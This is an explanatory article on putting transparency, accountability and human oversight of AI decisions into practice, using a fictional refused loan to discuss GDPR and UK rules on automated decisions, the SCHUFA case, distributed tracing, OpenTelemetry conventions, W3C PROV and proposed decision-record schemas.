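# Transparency, accountability and human oversight of AI decisions in complex systems: from principle to practice

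## The principles, and what putting them into practice requires

Governments, standards bodies and companies ask for transparency, accountability and human oversight from anyone who uses artificial intelligence (AI) to make, or help make, decisions about people. Transparency means giving a particular audience the information it needs to understand or check a system or a decision. Accountability is a duty to explain and justify one's conduct to someone who can question it and impose consequences. Human oversight means that a person can understand, question, change or stop what an AI system does. An applicant whom a bank wrongly turns down for a loan needs someone to tell her how the refusal came about, someone to answer for it, and someone with the power to reverse it.

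A principle is a general aim, such as "AI should be transparent". Principles are hard to act on when a decision comes out of a chain of programs, data suppliers, companies and people, because the explanation and the responsibility are divided among them. Acting on them then depends in large part on traceability, the ability to reconstruct from records how an organisation reached a decision and under whose authority.

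### What the OECD, UNESCO and NIST ask for

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which has 38 mostly wealthy member countries, adopted the first intergovernmental standard on AI, the *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence*, in 2019. The Recommendation has no legal force, but the countries that adhere to it make a political commitment to do their best to follow it. The leaders of the G20 welcomed principles drawn from it a month after its adoption, and the OECD revised it in 2023 and 2024. It is addressed to "AI actors", meaning everyone who plays an active part in the life of an AI system, including organisations that only operate one.

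The OECD's transparency principle asks AI actors to give people a general understanding of what a system can and cannot do, and to make them aware when they are dealing with one. Where it is "feasible and useful", they should also explain in plain language which data, factors and logic led to an output, and they should give people harmed by an output enough information to challenge it. The accountability principle makes AI actors responsible, according to their role, for the proper working of their systems. They should also keep datasets, processes and decisions traceable so that someone can analyse an output or respond to an inquiry.

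The OECD principles include human oversight as a safeguard under human rights and democratic values, not as a separate principle. It also appears in effect under safety, where the OECD wants mechanisms to override, repair or retire a system that risks undue harm. According to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks digital regulation, the 2024 revision replaced "human determination", a weaker phrase on most readings, with "human agency and oversight". It also moved traceability from the safety principle to accountability. At least on paper, records of how a system works are now meant to help answer questions about it as well as fix faults.

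In November 2021, the 193 member states of UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, adopted their own set of AI principles, including one on human oversight. It says states should ensure that they can always attribute ethical and legal responsibility for any stage of an AI system's life to a person or an existing legal entity. People may hand over control in limited contexts, but they keep final responsibility and, as a rule, should not cede life-and-death decisions to a machine. UNESCO is also the most specific of the three bodies about individual cases. It says anyone whose rights or freedoms a decision affects should be able to get the reasons for it and make their case to a designated staff member who can review and correct it.

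*AI RMF 1.0*, the voluntary risk management framework that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in 2023, treats "accountable and transparent" as a single characteristic of trustworthy AI because NIST holds that accountability depends on transparency. The framework separates three questions that others conflate: what happened in the system (transparency), how the system reached a decision (explainability), and why it reached that decision, in terms that mean something to the user (interpretability). Transparency also covers the people involved, including who made the decisions about deployment and use, and when. NIST warns that a transparent system may still be inaccurate or unfair.

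NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), the part of the framework that organisations work through, includes human oversight among its outcomes, although NIST's list of the characteristics of trustworthy AI omits it. Under the Core, organisations should define, assess and document their human oversight processes, and make someone responsible for disengaging or deactivating a system whose results depart from its intended use.

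The three bodies agree that people should learn something about the systems that affect them, that responsibility follows from role, and that good records help. They differ over how much an individual can insist on. UNESCO says an applicant should get reasons, while the OECD says an applicant should get an explanation where that is feasible and useful. None of the three specifies how long to keep records, how much time a reviewer should have or how fast someone must be able to stop a system. Williams, Cloete and colleagues, in *From transparency to accountability of intelligent systems*, compared a wide range of policy documents and found that they used different words for the same idea and gave the same word different meanings. The Montreal Declaration, a Canadian statement of AI ethics, includes access to source code in transparency. Britain's data protection regulator and the Alan Turing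 Institute define it as being clear, open and honest with people, which a bank could easily do without giving access to its source code.

### The complaint that principles stay on paper

Critics have complained that such principles do not reach practice for about as long as the principles have existed. In 2019 Anna Jobin and colleagues reviewed the ethics guidelines then in circulation and found convergence on transparency, justice and fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility, and privacy, according to Mäntymäki, Minkkinen and colleagues (2022), in *Putting AI Ethics into Practice*. Human oversight was not among the five. In the same year the ethicist Brent Mittelstadt argued that principles alone would not be enough, because AI development, unlike medicine, had no proven methods for putting them into practice. In 2022 Mäntymäki and colleagues still found many reviews of principles but little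 description of the organisational processes for acting on them. Williams and colleagues gave the example of the Montreal Declaration, which requires developers to respect people's autonomy but has no specific definition of autonomy and no means of enforcement. Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2026), in *Responsible AI*, cite a count of more than 160 sets of principles and call the gap between principles and practice persistent, but their preprint takes this claim from earlier literature and does not measure the gap.

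Since 2019, the European Union has made part of the list binding in its AI Act. In July 2026 NIST published draft guidance and templates for the documentation that organisations publish about their AI. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, the agency also plans to examine how logging should change so that investigators can work out what an AI system did, including how to handle data provenance and forensic evidence. NIST's work so far consists of drafts and plans, but it covers records, which the early declarations mostly did not.

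NIST is revising its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023). According to a notice above the document, the White House told the agency in July 2025 to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. That list doesn't include transparency, accountability or oversight, but the outcome about defining roles in human oversight sits under a heading on workforce diversity, so the revision may well affect it. In 2023 NIST left the evaluation of the framework's effectiveness to future activities, and there is still no official verdict on whether it works.

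### A refused loan

A fictional example with invented figures illustrates the difficulty. A bank handles 1,000 loan applications a day. Each one passes through six components run by three organisations: the bank, a credit bureau (a company that collects people's borrowing and repayment histories) and a software vendor.

| Component | Run by | Part in this application |
|---|---|---|
| Application form | Bank | Takes in the applicant's details and payslip |
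| Credit data feed | Credit bureau | Supplies her credit history |
| Language model that reads payslips | Vendor | Reads a monthly income of 3,200 euros as 2,300 |
| Scoring model | Bank | Gives her a score of 0.41 |
| Rules engine, a program that applies fixed if-then rules | Bank | Compares the score with the cut-off of 0.45 and proposes refusal |
| Case officer | Bank | Confirms the refusal |

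The misread income decided the outcome, because with the right figure she would have scored 0.52 and cleared the cut-off. A week earlier the vendor had changed its language model (a program trained on large amounts of text, used here to extract figures from documents) without changing the version name. At 1,000 applications a day, the changed model had processed about 7,000 by the time it reached hers. The timing alone does not prove that the change caused the misreading.

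Engineers call such an arrangement a distributed system, meaning that its parts run on separate machines, often in separate organisations, and work by exchanging messages. The scoring model receives a message giving an income of 2,300, which is an ordinary amount, so nothing further along the chain rejects it. People are in much the same position because, as NIST observes, those in charge of one part of the process often can neither fully see the other parts nor control them.

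Components of this kind usually keep their own logs, which are time-stamped lists of events. A trace links the records of everything that happened to one request, here a loan application, across all components. An engineer can learn from the vendor's log what the payslip reader did all day, but she needs a trace to learn that this particular reading led to this particular refusal. A trace exists only if somebody has built the links between the records. In this case three companies hold the records, and an engineer at the bank can open only the bank's.

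Rules about AI often distinguish the provider, which develops an AI system and puts it on the market, from the deployer, which uses it. For the payslip reader, the vendor is the provider and the bank is the deployer. The credit bureau is neither, because here it sends data and no AI system, although a wrong entry in its files could get an application rejected just as a misread payslip could. The OECD does account for such companies by counting data as "AI knowledge" and wanting AI actors to co-operate with suppliers of that knowledge when they manage risk.

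### From principle to evidence

Turning a principle into practice takes three steps: a requirement, a control and evidence. At this bank, the principle that a human must be able to intervene can go through all three.

The sentence is widely accepted as a principle, partly because it doesn't specify who the human is, when she can act, in which cases or with what power. It also covers both reversing a single decision, which UNESCO assigns to a designated member of staff, and stopping the system for everybody, which is the main subject of the OECD's language on overriding and decommissioning. These powers may belong to different people. For example, a case officer may be able to reverse a refusal but not to switch off the vendor's model, because that power belongs to a manager who may never see a refusal.

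A requirement settles those open points precisely enough for an outsider to find the bank in breach. For single decisions, the bank might require that before a refusal goes out, a case officer with the authority to reverse it can see the payslip beside the income figure, correct the figure and have the score recomputed. For the system as a whole, it might require that the head of lending can take the payslip reader out of service within an hour and send payslips to staff instead. NIST asks for documented processes and clear responsibilities, and leaves details such as the time limit, the officer's powers and what the screen shows to each organisation. That is reasonable in a framework for hospitals and banks alike, but an organisation can adopt the framework and still have to write these requirements itself.

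A control is a concrete step that enforces or checks the requirement. The bank could set up its letter-sending software to hold every refusal until an officer has entered a decision on a screen that displays both the payslip and the figure. Otherwise, the requirement depends on officers remembering it when they are busy. Another control could test the vendor's model each morning by sending it fifty payslips whose incomes staff have already checked, and automatically raise an alarm if the readings are wrong. If the vendor's change made the model worse at reading payslips, this test would have had a fair chance of catching it, whether or not the version name changed.

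Mäntymäki and colleagues use an hourglass to describe how principles become controls. Demands from law, ethics guidelines and outside stakeholders enter at the top, pass through the organisation's strategy and values at the narrow middle, and come out at the bottom as tasks for particular systems, such as version control, performance monitoring and health checks. The team developed the model with companies and tested it with one large Finnish financial firm. One firm is limited evidence for a general method, but the list gives an idea of how small the tasks are by the time a principle is applied to a real system.

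Evidence is a record that lets someone who was not there see that the control operated. A policy document is the easiest kind to produce. In the Playbook that accompanies the framework, NIST suggests that organisations ask what policies they have developed to keep their use of AI consistent with their stated values. A bank can answer that truthfully by pointing to a policy document. The document is good evidence that the bank intended to have a control, and test results would be good evidence that it built one, but the applicant can learn nothing about her own refusal from either. That requires a record of the individual decision, showing which officer acted, when and on what authority, which payslip and which figure were on the screen, which versions of the models ran, and what the officer did.

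Someone must also have the right to ask for the record. Williams and colleagues regard accountability as the key concept because they find it hard to see how a demand for transparency could take effect unless somebody has to answer for failing to meet it. A bank would therefore do well to work out its requirements from the questions that an applicant, an auditor or a court could ask it.

The bank in the example has a record that an officer confirmed the refusal. This shows that a person took part, but not that the officer could have noticed the wrong income, because the record would look the same whether the payslip was on the screen or in another company's files. If the bank had also recorded the payslip reader's version, an investigator who relied on that record would wrongly conclude that nothing had changed, because the vendor kept the same version name when it changed the reader.

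## What counts as a decision when many components contribute

The bank can show that an officer confirmed the refusal, but by then the payslip reader had determined the applicant's income, the scoring model had used it to produce a score of 0.41, and the rules engine had proposed a refusal. Before the bank can keep a record of the decision, it has to settle where the decision starts and stops. Lawyers call this the problem of locating decisions, a phrase that Davis and Schwemer (2023), in *Rethinking Decisions under Article 22 of the GDPR*, credit to Reuben Binns and Michael Veale. Binns and Veale (2021), in *Is That Your Final Decision?*, doubted that courts or regulators could find clear and consistent answers for many realistic processes.

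The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, defines a decision broadly in *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), where ADM stands for automated decision-making. A decision is a conclusion or outcome that follows some consideration or analysis and may influence what happens next or engage a person's rights. Under that definition, the score, the proposed refusal and the officer's confirmation could each count as a decision.

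### Three candidate units

An organisation can build its records around one model output, around one case from start to finish, or around one episode of an AI agent's activity. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by calling tools and other systems. The loan process described so far has no agent, so the last row of the table supposes that the bank uses one to collect and check documents.

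| Unit | What the record holds for this refusal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| One model output | The payslip image, the reading of 2,300, the version name and the time | What the bank did with the figure |
| One case | The application, credit history, income figure, score, cut-off, confirmation and letter | The steps inside each component, and faults that appear only across many cases |
| One agent episode | The agent's goal, its tool calls in order, what it read and where it stopped | What people and other systems did before and after |

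A single output is the natural unit for testing a model but a poor one for explaining a refusal. The scoring model correctly calculated 0.41 from a wrong income, so a reviewer who checked only that output would pass it. The applicant would recognise the case as the unit, since it runs from her application to her letter. But her case file does not show that the vendor's changed model has read about 7,000 other payslips.

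An episode need not correspond to a single case. An agent might work through forty applications in one run, or return to one application three times in a week as documents arrive. If the bank files records by run, it mixes applicants together, but filing them by applicant splits the record of one run across several files.

What to record is a separate question from which unit to choose. The trade publication TechTarget distinguishes an audit trail, which covers what happened, when, who did it and whether someone approved it, from a decision trail. A decision trail adds the evidence available, what the AI summarised or scored, what the reviewer saw, what she accepted or questioned, which rule applied and who owned the result. For the loan, an audit trail might show that the score was generated and a refusal proposed at 14:06, and that the officer confirmed the refusal at 14:09. Those entries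 could all be accurate without showing that the income was wrong. A decision trail is close to what engineers call a decision record, which keeps together the inputs, versions, rules, outputs, human actions and authority behind one decision.

### When a score is itself the decision

In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA case, the European Union's highest court, the CJEU, had to determine where a decision had been made. SCHUFA is a private German company that scores people's creditworthiness by predicting that they will behave as others with similar characteristics have behaved. A lender refused a loan to a woman, OQ, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA to give her its data on her and to delete entries that she said were wrong. The company gave her the score and a broad outline of its method, but withheld the factors and their weights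 as trade secrets. It added that its clients, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

The data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse rejected her complaint, and she appealed to the administrative court in Wiesbaden. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The Wiesbaden court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) whether the automated calculation of a credit score already counts as such a decision when a lender "draws strongly" on it.

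The CJEU held that it does, and reached that answer through three conditions:

1. There must be a decision. The GDPR leaves the word undefined, but its preamble includes "a measure" that affects someone, and the Court found this broad enough to cover a credit score.
2. The decision must rest solely on automated processing. The scoring was profiling, which means the automated use of personal data to evaluate a person, so it met this condition.
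3. The effect must be legal or similarly significant. Here the Court relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that a low score led banks to refuse in almost all cases.

The Court reasoned that if the score were only preparation for the bank's decision, OQ could not demand from SCHUFA the information about the logic involved that the GDPR attaches to automated decisions. The bank might owe her that information but generally would not have it. The broad reading closes that gap. It also makes such scoring unlawful unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent or authorisation in national law. According to the law firm Michalsons, the CJEU sent the case back to the Wiesbaden court to rule on whether German law provided such an exception.

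Before the judgment, Davis and Schwemer argued for a broad reading and set out the obvious objection that it empties the word "solely" of meaning, because if every score along the way is a decision, a human at the end makes no difference. The CJEU's reading is narrower because it applies only where the score plays a determining role. As a result, whether a score is a decision depends on how someone else uses it. The same number could be a decision when one lender follows it automatically and mere information when another weighs it against a conversation with the customer.

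In the loan example, the credit bureau sends a credit history and no score, so the ruling does not clearly apply to it. The bank's own scoring model is a closer match. The applicant does not have to go through a second company for an explanation, but the ruling's reasoning about almost automatic refusals could still apply if officers confirm nearly everything the rules engine proposes. The ruling probably does not cover the payslip reader, since copying an income from a page does not evaluate the applicant. A lawyer looking for the decision would therefore settle on the score, although the mistake happened one step earlier.

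### The UK's test of human involvement

The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D, which came fully into force on 5 February 2026. Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement", and anyone judging this must consider how far the decision rests on profiling. Article 22B restricts decisions that use sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity. Article 22C covers every significant, solely automated decision that uses personal data, sensitive or not. The organisation must inform people about the decision, let them make representations and contest the result, and provide human intervention on request. Article 22D allows ministers, with Parliament's approval, to specify cases that do or do not count as meaningful involvement.

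The ICO describes the law as having moved from a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards. The classification still matters, because the Article 22C safeguards do not apply if the officer's involvement is meaningful. The Act has a looser test for the intelligence services, whose decisions are "entirely" automated only if the process gives no human an opportunity to accept, reject or influence the outcome. If an officer could have intervened but never did, the decisions would not be "entirely" automated under that test, but her involvement would probably not count as meaningful under Article 22A.

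The ICO's draft guidance of March 2026 gives more detail on the ordinary test. The reviewer should have the authority to change the outcome, understand the system and its limits, consider the relevant data and act before the decision takes effect. She has to do this for every person, so spot checks are not enough. The organisation should record how she took part. Designing the system does not count as taking part in the decision. The law firm Edwin Coe, in *AI and recruitment*, expected the final version later in 2026.

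The guidance also distinguishes evaluation from applying a fixed rule. If a shop decides in advance which payment cards to accept, the program that rejects other cards is not making a decision. By that logic, comparing 0.41 with 0.45 carries out a choice the bank's managers made when they set the cut-off, and the judgement about the applicant lies in the score. The CJEU's reasoning leads to the same conclusion.

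But the British test works only once someone has said which step is the decision. If the bank treats the officer's confirmation as the decision, a human took part and the question is whether her part was meaningful, but if it treats the score as the decision, no human was involved. The ICO warns in *What is ADM?* (2026) that organisations that misidentify the decision will more easily misjudge the human involvement as well. Whether a reviewer in the officer's position can change outcomes in practice is a separate question about human oversight.

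### The khipu problem

A record can cover the right unit and still be useless if nobody knows how to read it. Tallam (2026), in *The Khipu Problem*, a preprint by a single author at the company Kamiwaza AI, names this risk after the knotted cords the Inca used to keep records. Many cords survive, but the institution that could read them is gone. Tallam argues that AI records may become unreadable in the same way. An organisation could keep every log, model version and approval, and still be unable to say which tool call belonged to which action, or whether a person changed the outcome or only watched.

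Tallam proposes the "distributed cognitive episode" as the unit, meaning a bounded stretch of activity across models, tools, people and policies that ends in a consequential outcome. In the loan process, that would be roughly the whole case. Tallam writes an episode as e = ⟨i, q, a, b, s, ρ, o, T⟩, where the letters stand for its identity, the requester, the authority behind the action, the boundaries in force, the evidence in scope, the software that ran, the outcome and the surviving traces. The record passes if a later reader can recover the first seven from the traces without relying on insiders' memory.

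Tallam then distinguishes three problems with evidence, each with its own response. Evidence is missing if, for example, nobody saved the officer's screen, and the bank should try to recover it or lower its confidence. It is ambiguous if, for example, the log shows that she opened the payslip for two seconds but not whether she read it, and the bank should review the point. It is structurally unreadable if there is no stable way to tell which records make up one action, in which case Tallam wants the organisation to block or restrict the action, or refuse to treat its outcome as settled.

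The premise that several components together produce an outcome is sound, and the SCHUFA facts illustrate it. The premise that people lose the ability to read records that still exist is plausible, particularly when a vendor's staff leave or a bank retires a system. But Tallam supports this second premise only with argument, notation and citations to six of the author's own manuscripts, and gives no experiment or example of an audit that failed this way.

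The separate category of unreadable evidence is the most doubtful part. If the bank cannot match the vendor's log to the applicant because her application number was not sent with the payslip, it knows what it lacks. By Tallam's definition that is missing evidence, and the remedy is a shared identifier of the kind engineers use to link records. The category is useful only where nobody decided beforehand what counted as one action, for instance if the applicant reapplies with a corrected payslip and staff disagree about whether this is the same case. The standard for passing is also too strict, since reading any log takes some background knowledge. Tallam's list of things to recover is more useful as a checklist than as a definition.

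### Three hard cases

A tool ranks 200 job applicants, and a manager reads from the top and hires one of the first thirty. The applicant ranked 140th never receives a rejection, so there is no event to log for her.

The ICO found examples of this when it contacted 37 employers for *Recruitment rewired*, a report on automated hiring. Most thought their tools only supported human decisions, but the ICO judged that 16 were probably making automated ones. The evidence came from voluntary discussions with employers the ICO had picked as likely users of such tools, so the figures do not show how common the practice is. In one case study from the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, a manager studies the candidates the tool marks green and glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats the red rejections as solely automated, even though the manager clicked the button. If the manager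 had weighed every candidate's answers and CV, the ICO would have accepted the involvement as meaningful. Binns and Veale had foreseen that a process with adequate human input overall could be fully automated for some of the people in it.

The unit of decision here is one candidate at one stage, and the outcome is that the stage closed with her file unopened. The employer has to create a record of this deliberately. The record has to include her rank, the point at which the manager stopped reading, and the list as it stood then, because her rank depends on the other 199 candidates.

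A loan officer reads a language model's 150-word summary of a thirty-page file. Every sentence in the summary is true, but it leaves out the file's mention that the applicant was on unpaid leave in the month of her payslip. The officer freely chooses to refuse the loan.

The ICO says meeting summaries usually fall outside the rules on automated decisions because most have no significant effect. Davis and Schwemer would extend "decision" to recommendations and other measures that lead to a particular result. Their example is a hypothetical tool that finds similar past cases for an official deciding on a welfare benefit. A summary is harder to classify than a credit score because it has no high or low value whose consequences a court could assess. It makes more sense to treat it as part of the case than as a separate decision. The bank then needs to keep both the summary and the file behind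 it, since a reviewer can find the omission only by comparing them.

A bank's agent assesses a small firm's loan application, with a limit of 400 tool calls. It uses 380 on old debts and 20 on current orders, reaches the limit and recommends refusal. Each call was authorized and returned accurate data. A reviewer who checked every output would find no errors, and at a minute each would need six hours and forty minutes. In a case file, the whole run might appear as a single line with the recommendation.

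The fault lies in the sequence of the agent's calls and the point where it stopped, so the record has to cover the whole episode. Tallam's division of evidence into what the system used, what it could have used and what it could not reach helps here. A list of the order books that the agent did not open would let the reviewer find the problem in minutes.

### A working rule

The bank can start from an outcome that somebody could contest, including a failure to respond that has become final. It then works backwards to include every step that could have changed the outcome if it had gone differently. Those steps form one case, in which the bank files model outputs and agent episodes as entries. Where a single automated step settles the outcome almost every time, the bank should also treat that step as a separate decision, as the CJEU did with the score, and give it its own reasons and owner.

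This is close to Tallam's advice to choose the smallest unit that preserves the structure relevant to the judgement at hand. Other judgements need different units. For example, to find out whether its changed model misreads payslips, the vendor should look at outputs from thousands of applications rather than at one refusal.

The rule's weakest point is that the bank has to decide what to record before it knows which steps could change an outcome, and often it can learn that only from the records. If the bank had applied the rule a month before the refusal, it would have listed the payslip reader under the vendor's version name and had no reason to ask for anything that could reveal a change made under the same name.

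## Traceability: linking the records of one decision

Once the bank has decided which steps were part of the refusal, it has to link their records. The credit bureau files its reply under a customer number, the vendor files the payslip under a job number, and the bank files everything else under the application number. Nothing in these records links a particular reading of a payslip to a particular score.

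### What traceability adds to a log

The software standard ISO/IEC/IEEE 12207, quoted in *From Traceability to Justifiability* (2026), defines traceability as the degree to which people can establish a relationship between two or more items, such as a requirement and the test that checks it. One of NIST's security controls also covers authority and calls for people to be able to trace an action to whoever the system took it on behalf of.

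*Outlining Traceability* (Kroll, 2021) sets a stricter standard, under which traceability means establishing how a system worked, how people created it and for what purpose, well enough to explain why it behaves as it does. Kroll drew these requirements from AI principles and policy documents around the world, compared them with the available tools and found gaps. Under this definition, the file on the refusal is incomplete without the managers' reasons for setting the cut-off at 0.45 and the tests the bank ran before it bought the payslip reader. Those records come from meetings, contracts and emails rather than from the processing of an application, so somebody has to file them where a person investigating the refusal would look.

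The components' logs are only the raw material for traceability. Provenance is the history of a piece of data. Here, the figure of 2,300 came from the vendor's model, which processed an image the applicant uploaded. An explanation gives reasons for an output, and in this case it could mislead. Software that explains credit scores might correctly report that a low income reduced her score, because the scoring model received an income of 2,300. Traceability would let an investigator follow that figure back to the payslip.

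*From Traceability to Justifiability* adds to the standards' definitions the caution that none of the tools that produce the records can judge whether the links justify the outcome. The bank might prove that an officer with the right authority confirmed the refusal and still be unable to explain why she did.

### Passing an identifier from program to program

The usual way of linking records across machines is distributed tracing. Its basic unit is the span, a record of one piece of work with a start time, an end time and details such as the program's name. Naik, Saroj and colleagues (2026), in *Traccia*, describe a trace as a graph of such spans. They are writing about their own company's product, but on this point they follow common practice. With the widely used Trace Context format, the refusal would go like this:

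1. The bank's application program receives the form. It draws a random trace identifier, 32 characters long, and a shorter span identifier for its own work.
2. When it sends the payslip to the vendor, it puts both identifiers in the message's header, the part that holds delivery details.
3. The vendor's program copies the trace identifier into its own span, draws a new span identifier for itself, and stores the span identifier it received as its "parent".
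4. Any program that calls another one does the same, passing on the trace identifier together with its own span identifier.
5. Each program sends its finished span to a collecting service. An engineer who searches there for the trace identifier gets all the spans, and software arranges them into a tree by their parents.

No program has to know the whole chain. With shortened identifiers, the result would be:

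| Component | Trace | Span | Parent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application form | 7f3a | 01 | none |
| Credit data feed | 7f3a | 02 | 01 |
| Payslip reader | 7f3a | 03 | 01 |
| Scoring model | 7f3a | 04 | 01 |
| Rules engine | 7f3a | 05 | 04 |
| Case officer's screen | 7f3a | 06 | 05 |

The method fails wherever a program doesn't pass the identifier on. If the vendor ignores the header and starts its own trace, span 03 will be missing from the bank's tree. The case officer may open the file three days later in a different program, so the bank has to store the trace identifier with the case. If the applicant sends in a corrected payslip, a new trace begins, and only her application number connects it with the old one. The bank therefore also needs to attach that number to each trace, at least in its own systems.

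Even an unbroken tree doesn't show where each program got its data, which matters to the applicant. The parent column records only which program called which. The application program called the scoring model, so the scoring model's parent is span 01, although the number that led to the rejection came from span 03. An engineer sees the payslip reader and the scoring model on separate branches, and has to know the software to work out that the scoring model used the payslip reader's output.

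### What a standard trace keeps about a model call

How much an investigator learns from a trace depends on the details programmers record in each span. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project whose formats many monitoring products share, defines common names for those details in its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*.

For every call to a model, the conventions require software to record the kind of operation, the provider's name and, if available, the name of the requested model. They only recommend recording the name of the model that answered, the settings, and the number of input and output tokens (the chunks of text that a model processes). The prompt, the answer and the standing instructions are "opt-in", so software leaves them out unless somebody switches them on. OpenTelemetry warns that the messages are likely to contain personal information.

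So if the vendor follows the conventions and keeps the default settings, its span records when the model answered (14:05) and how many tokens it used, but neither the payslip nor the 2,300. This default is sensible for a tool that engineers use to find slow or failing calls, since applicants' payslips should not be in a monitoring system that much of the engineering department can open. But it means the bank cannot rely on default tracing to produce a decision record.

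A trace may also name the wrong provider. Many services forward requests through an interface that imitates another company's, and OpenTelemetry notes that the name in the provider field may differ from that of the company supplying the model. This can happen when the vendor rents its model from a fourth company.

The vocabulary is also still changing. OpenTelemetry marks these conventions, and the companion set in its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, as in development. In *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, an article for the software vendor TrueFoundry, Wang (2026) reports that the project moved them to a separate repository in June 2026 and had made no official release there by 21 August. According to a version history by the database company Greptime (2026), one update renamed the provider field. OpenTelemetry tells makers of existing software to keep the old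 names by default, so a bank could easily hold records in both vocabularies, and a search for the new name alone would miss the records that use the old one. Anyone who will need the records years later would do better to copy the important fields into their own format and note which version they came from.

Records of what an AI agent did often don't show what permission it had. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) gives the example of a tool history that shows an agent sent a message, but may not show whose request authorised the recipient, which company policy allowed the message, whether it contained private data, or who can retract it. A developer can reproduce a fault without these details, but a person who received the message in error needs them.

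### Describing the data: entities, activities and agents

To record where the 2,300 went, the bank needs to describe the data as well as the calls. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets standards for the web, published a way to do this, called PROV, in 2013. PROV has three building blocks. An entity is a thing, such as a document or a figure. An activity happens over a period of time and uses or produces entities. An agent bears some responsibility for an activity, and may be a person, an organisation or a piece of software, with or without AI.

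Named relations connect the blocks. Written in PROV's terms, the refusal runs backwards like this:

letter → *wasGeneratedBy* → officer's confirmation → *used* → proposed refusal → *wasGeneratedBy* → rule check → *used* → score of 0.41 → *wasGeneratedBy* → scoring → *used* → income of 2,300 → *wasGeneratedBy* → payslip reading → *used* → payslip image

An investigator reaches the image in eight steps and sees that it shows an income of 3,200. Other relations record the people and companies involved, for instance that the officer acted on behalf of the bank and that the vendor's software carried out the reading. The investigator can also trace the records forwards, and could find the other 7,000 or so applicants by asking for every figure the payslip reader has produced since the vendor's change.

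PROV defines how to express provenance records, but not what an organisation should record. *Decision Provenance* (Singh, Cobbe and Norval, 2018) addresses that question for systems that involve many organisations. Its concept of "decision provenance" covers the chain of inputs to a decision, the nature of the decision, its later effects, and the organisations involved at each point. The record of later effects matters to the applicant. If the bank reports the refusal to the credit bureau and a second lender later counts it against her, correcting the bank's file does not correct the second lender's.

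Singh and colleagues distinguish two ways to capture such records. In "disclosed" capture, programmers write into each application what it should record. The records are tidy but contain only what somebody thought of beforehand. In "observed" capture, the operating system or underlying platform records every flow of data between programs, whatever the programmers intended. This makes it harder to miss something, but the record is huge and tangled, and the method works only inside one operator's environment. It also cannot capture some things, such as what the case officer was thinking. Singh and colleagues expect that most organisations will need both methods. In the loan process, the bank could observe the figure of 2,300 arriving from the vendor but would have to ask the officer for her reasons.

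Singh and colleagues acknowledge that tracing a decision across companies is difficult. Each organisation would store its own part of the chain, so somebody has to reconcile the parts, and the people keeping the records know that these may be used as evidence against them. Good records can also clear a company of blame, which gives it a reason to keep them. In this applicant's case, the bank gains from a record showing that the wrong figure came from outside, but the vendor gains nothing from making that easy to prove. Contracts can help, and Singh and colleagues suggest that companies could insist on seeing how others use their data and services. The paper offers an argument and a research agenda but no working system, so it gives no idea of what this would cost.

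### The fragmented trace and the Decision Event Schema

*Decision Trace Schema for Governance Evidence in Real-Time Risk Systems* (Solozobov, 2026), a preprint by a single independent researcher, is the most detailed recent attempt to list what a decision record should contain. It starts from what Solozobov calls the Fragmented Trace Problem. Machine learning software logs what a model received and returned, rules engines log which rules fired, and monitoring platforms log system health and data movement. Governance frameworks prescribe what an organisation should record but don't provide a format. Nothing requires the three kinds of log to be linked, so no single log contains the whole decision.

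The loan process fits this description well. The bank has one log for the scoring model, another for the rules engine and a third for its network, and the officer's confirmation is in a case management system. Solozobov's count of four separate "layers" is less convincing. Three of them are kinds of log, but governance frameworks don't generate logs. They are a source of requirements, which nobody has turned into a file format.

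His answer is the Decision Event Schema, a template for one structured record per decision. Each of its six groups of fields is meant to resist a particular way in which records deteriorate over time. The group on connections between systems, for example, is there because records tend to cover less of a process as an organisation adds links to it. Solozobov found the other five groups proposed separately in the literature, and presents the group on connections as his own contribution.

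Ten fields are compulsory in every record:

- the version of the schema
- an identifier for the decision
- the type of decision
- the type of logic (rules, model, a mixture or a human)
- the output
- whether a human overrode the system
- the time
- a sequence number
- a cryptographic link to the previous record, so that later tampering shows
- the evidence tier, meaning how complete the record is

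Records come in three tiers. A lightweight record holds little more than the ten fields and takes about 200 to 500 bytes. A "sampled" record adds the inputs and a shortened account of the logic, and takes 2 to 5 kilobytes. It is used for decisions that cross some threshold of risk or uncertainty. A full record fills all six groups and takes 5 to 20 kilobytes. Each record includes its tier as a field, so an auditor can tell a deliberately short record from one that has lost its contents.

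None of the ten compulsory fields holds the inputs, so a lightweight record of the refusal could pass validation without the income, the payslip reader or the officer's name. Thresholds would not have helped either, because 2,300 is an ordinary income and nothing about the application looked uncertain. Solozobov advises organisations to keep at least the middle tier for every decision by a system that the EU's AI Act classes as high-risk. That tier would include the applicant's income, so whether it is recorded depends on how the bank sets the tiers.

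### How the schema compares with other formats

Solozobov searched four academic databases and reports that none of more than 25 existing formats covers all the layers. OpenTelemetry records what happened in a system, but not whether the decision process was adequate. PROV records where data came from, but has no fields for decision quality or human overrides. One format for military decision software links each algorithm's output to its inputs, but only if all the algorithms share a single message system, and companies that deal with each other rarely have one in common.

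The closest match he found is the decision log of Open Policy Agent, an open-source rules engine. It records each decision's identifier and time, the rule and its version, the input and the result. It does not record details of any machine learning model, the origin of the inputs, links to other systems, measures of quality or human overrides.

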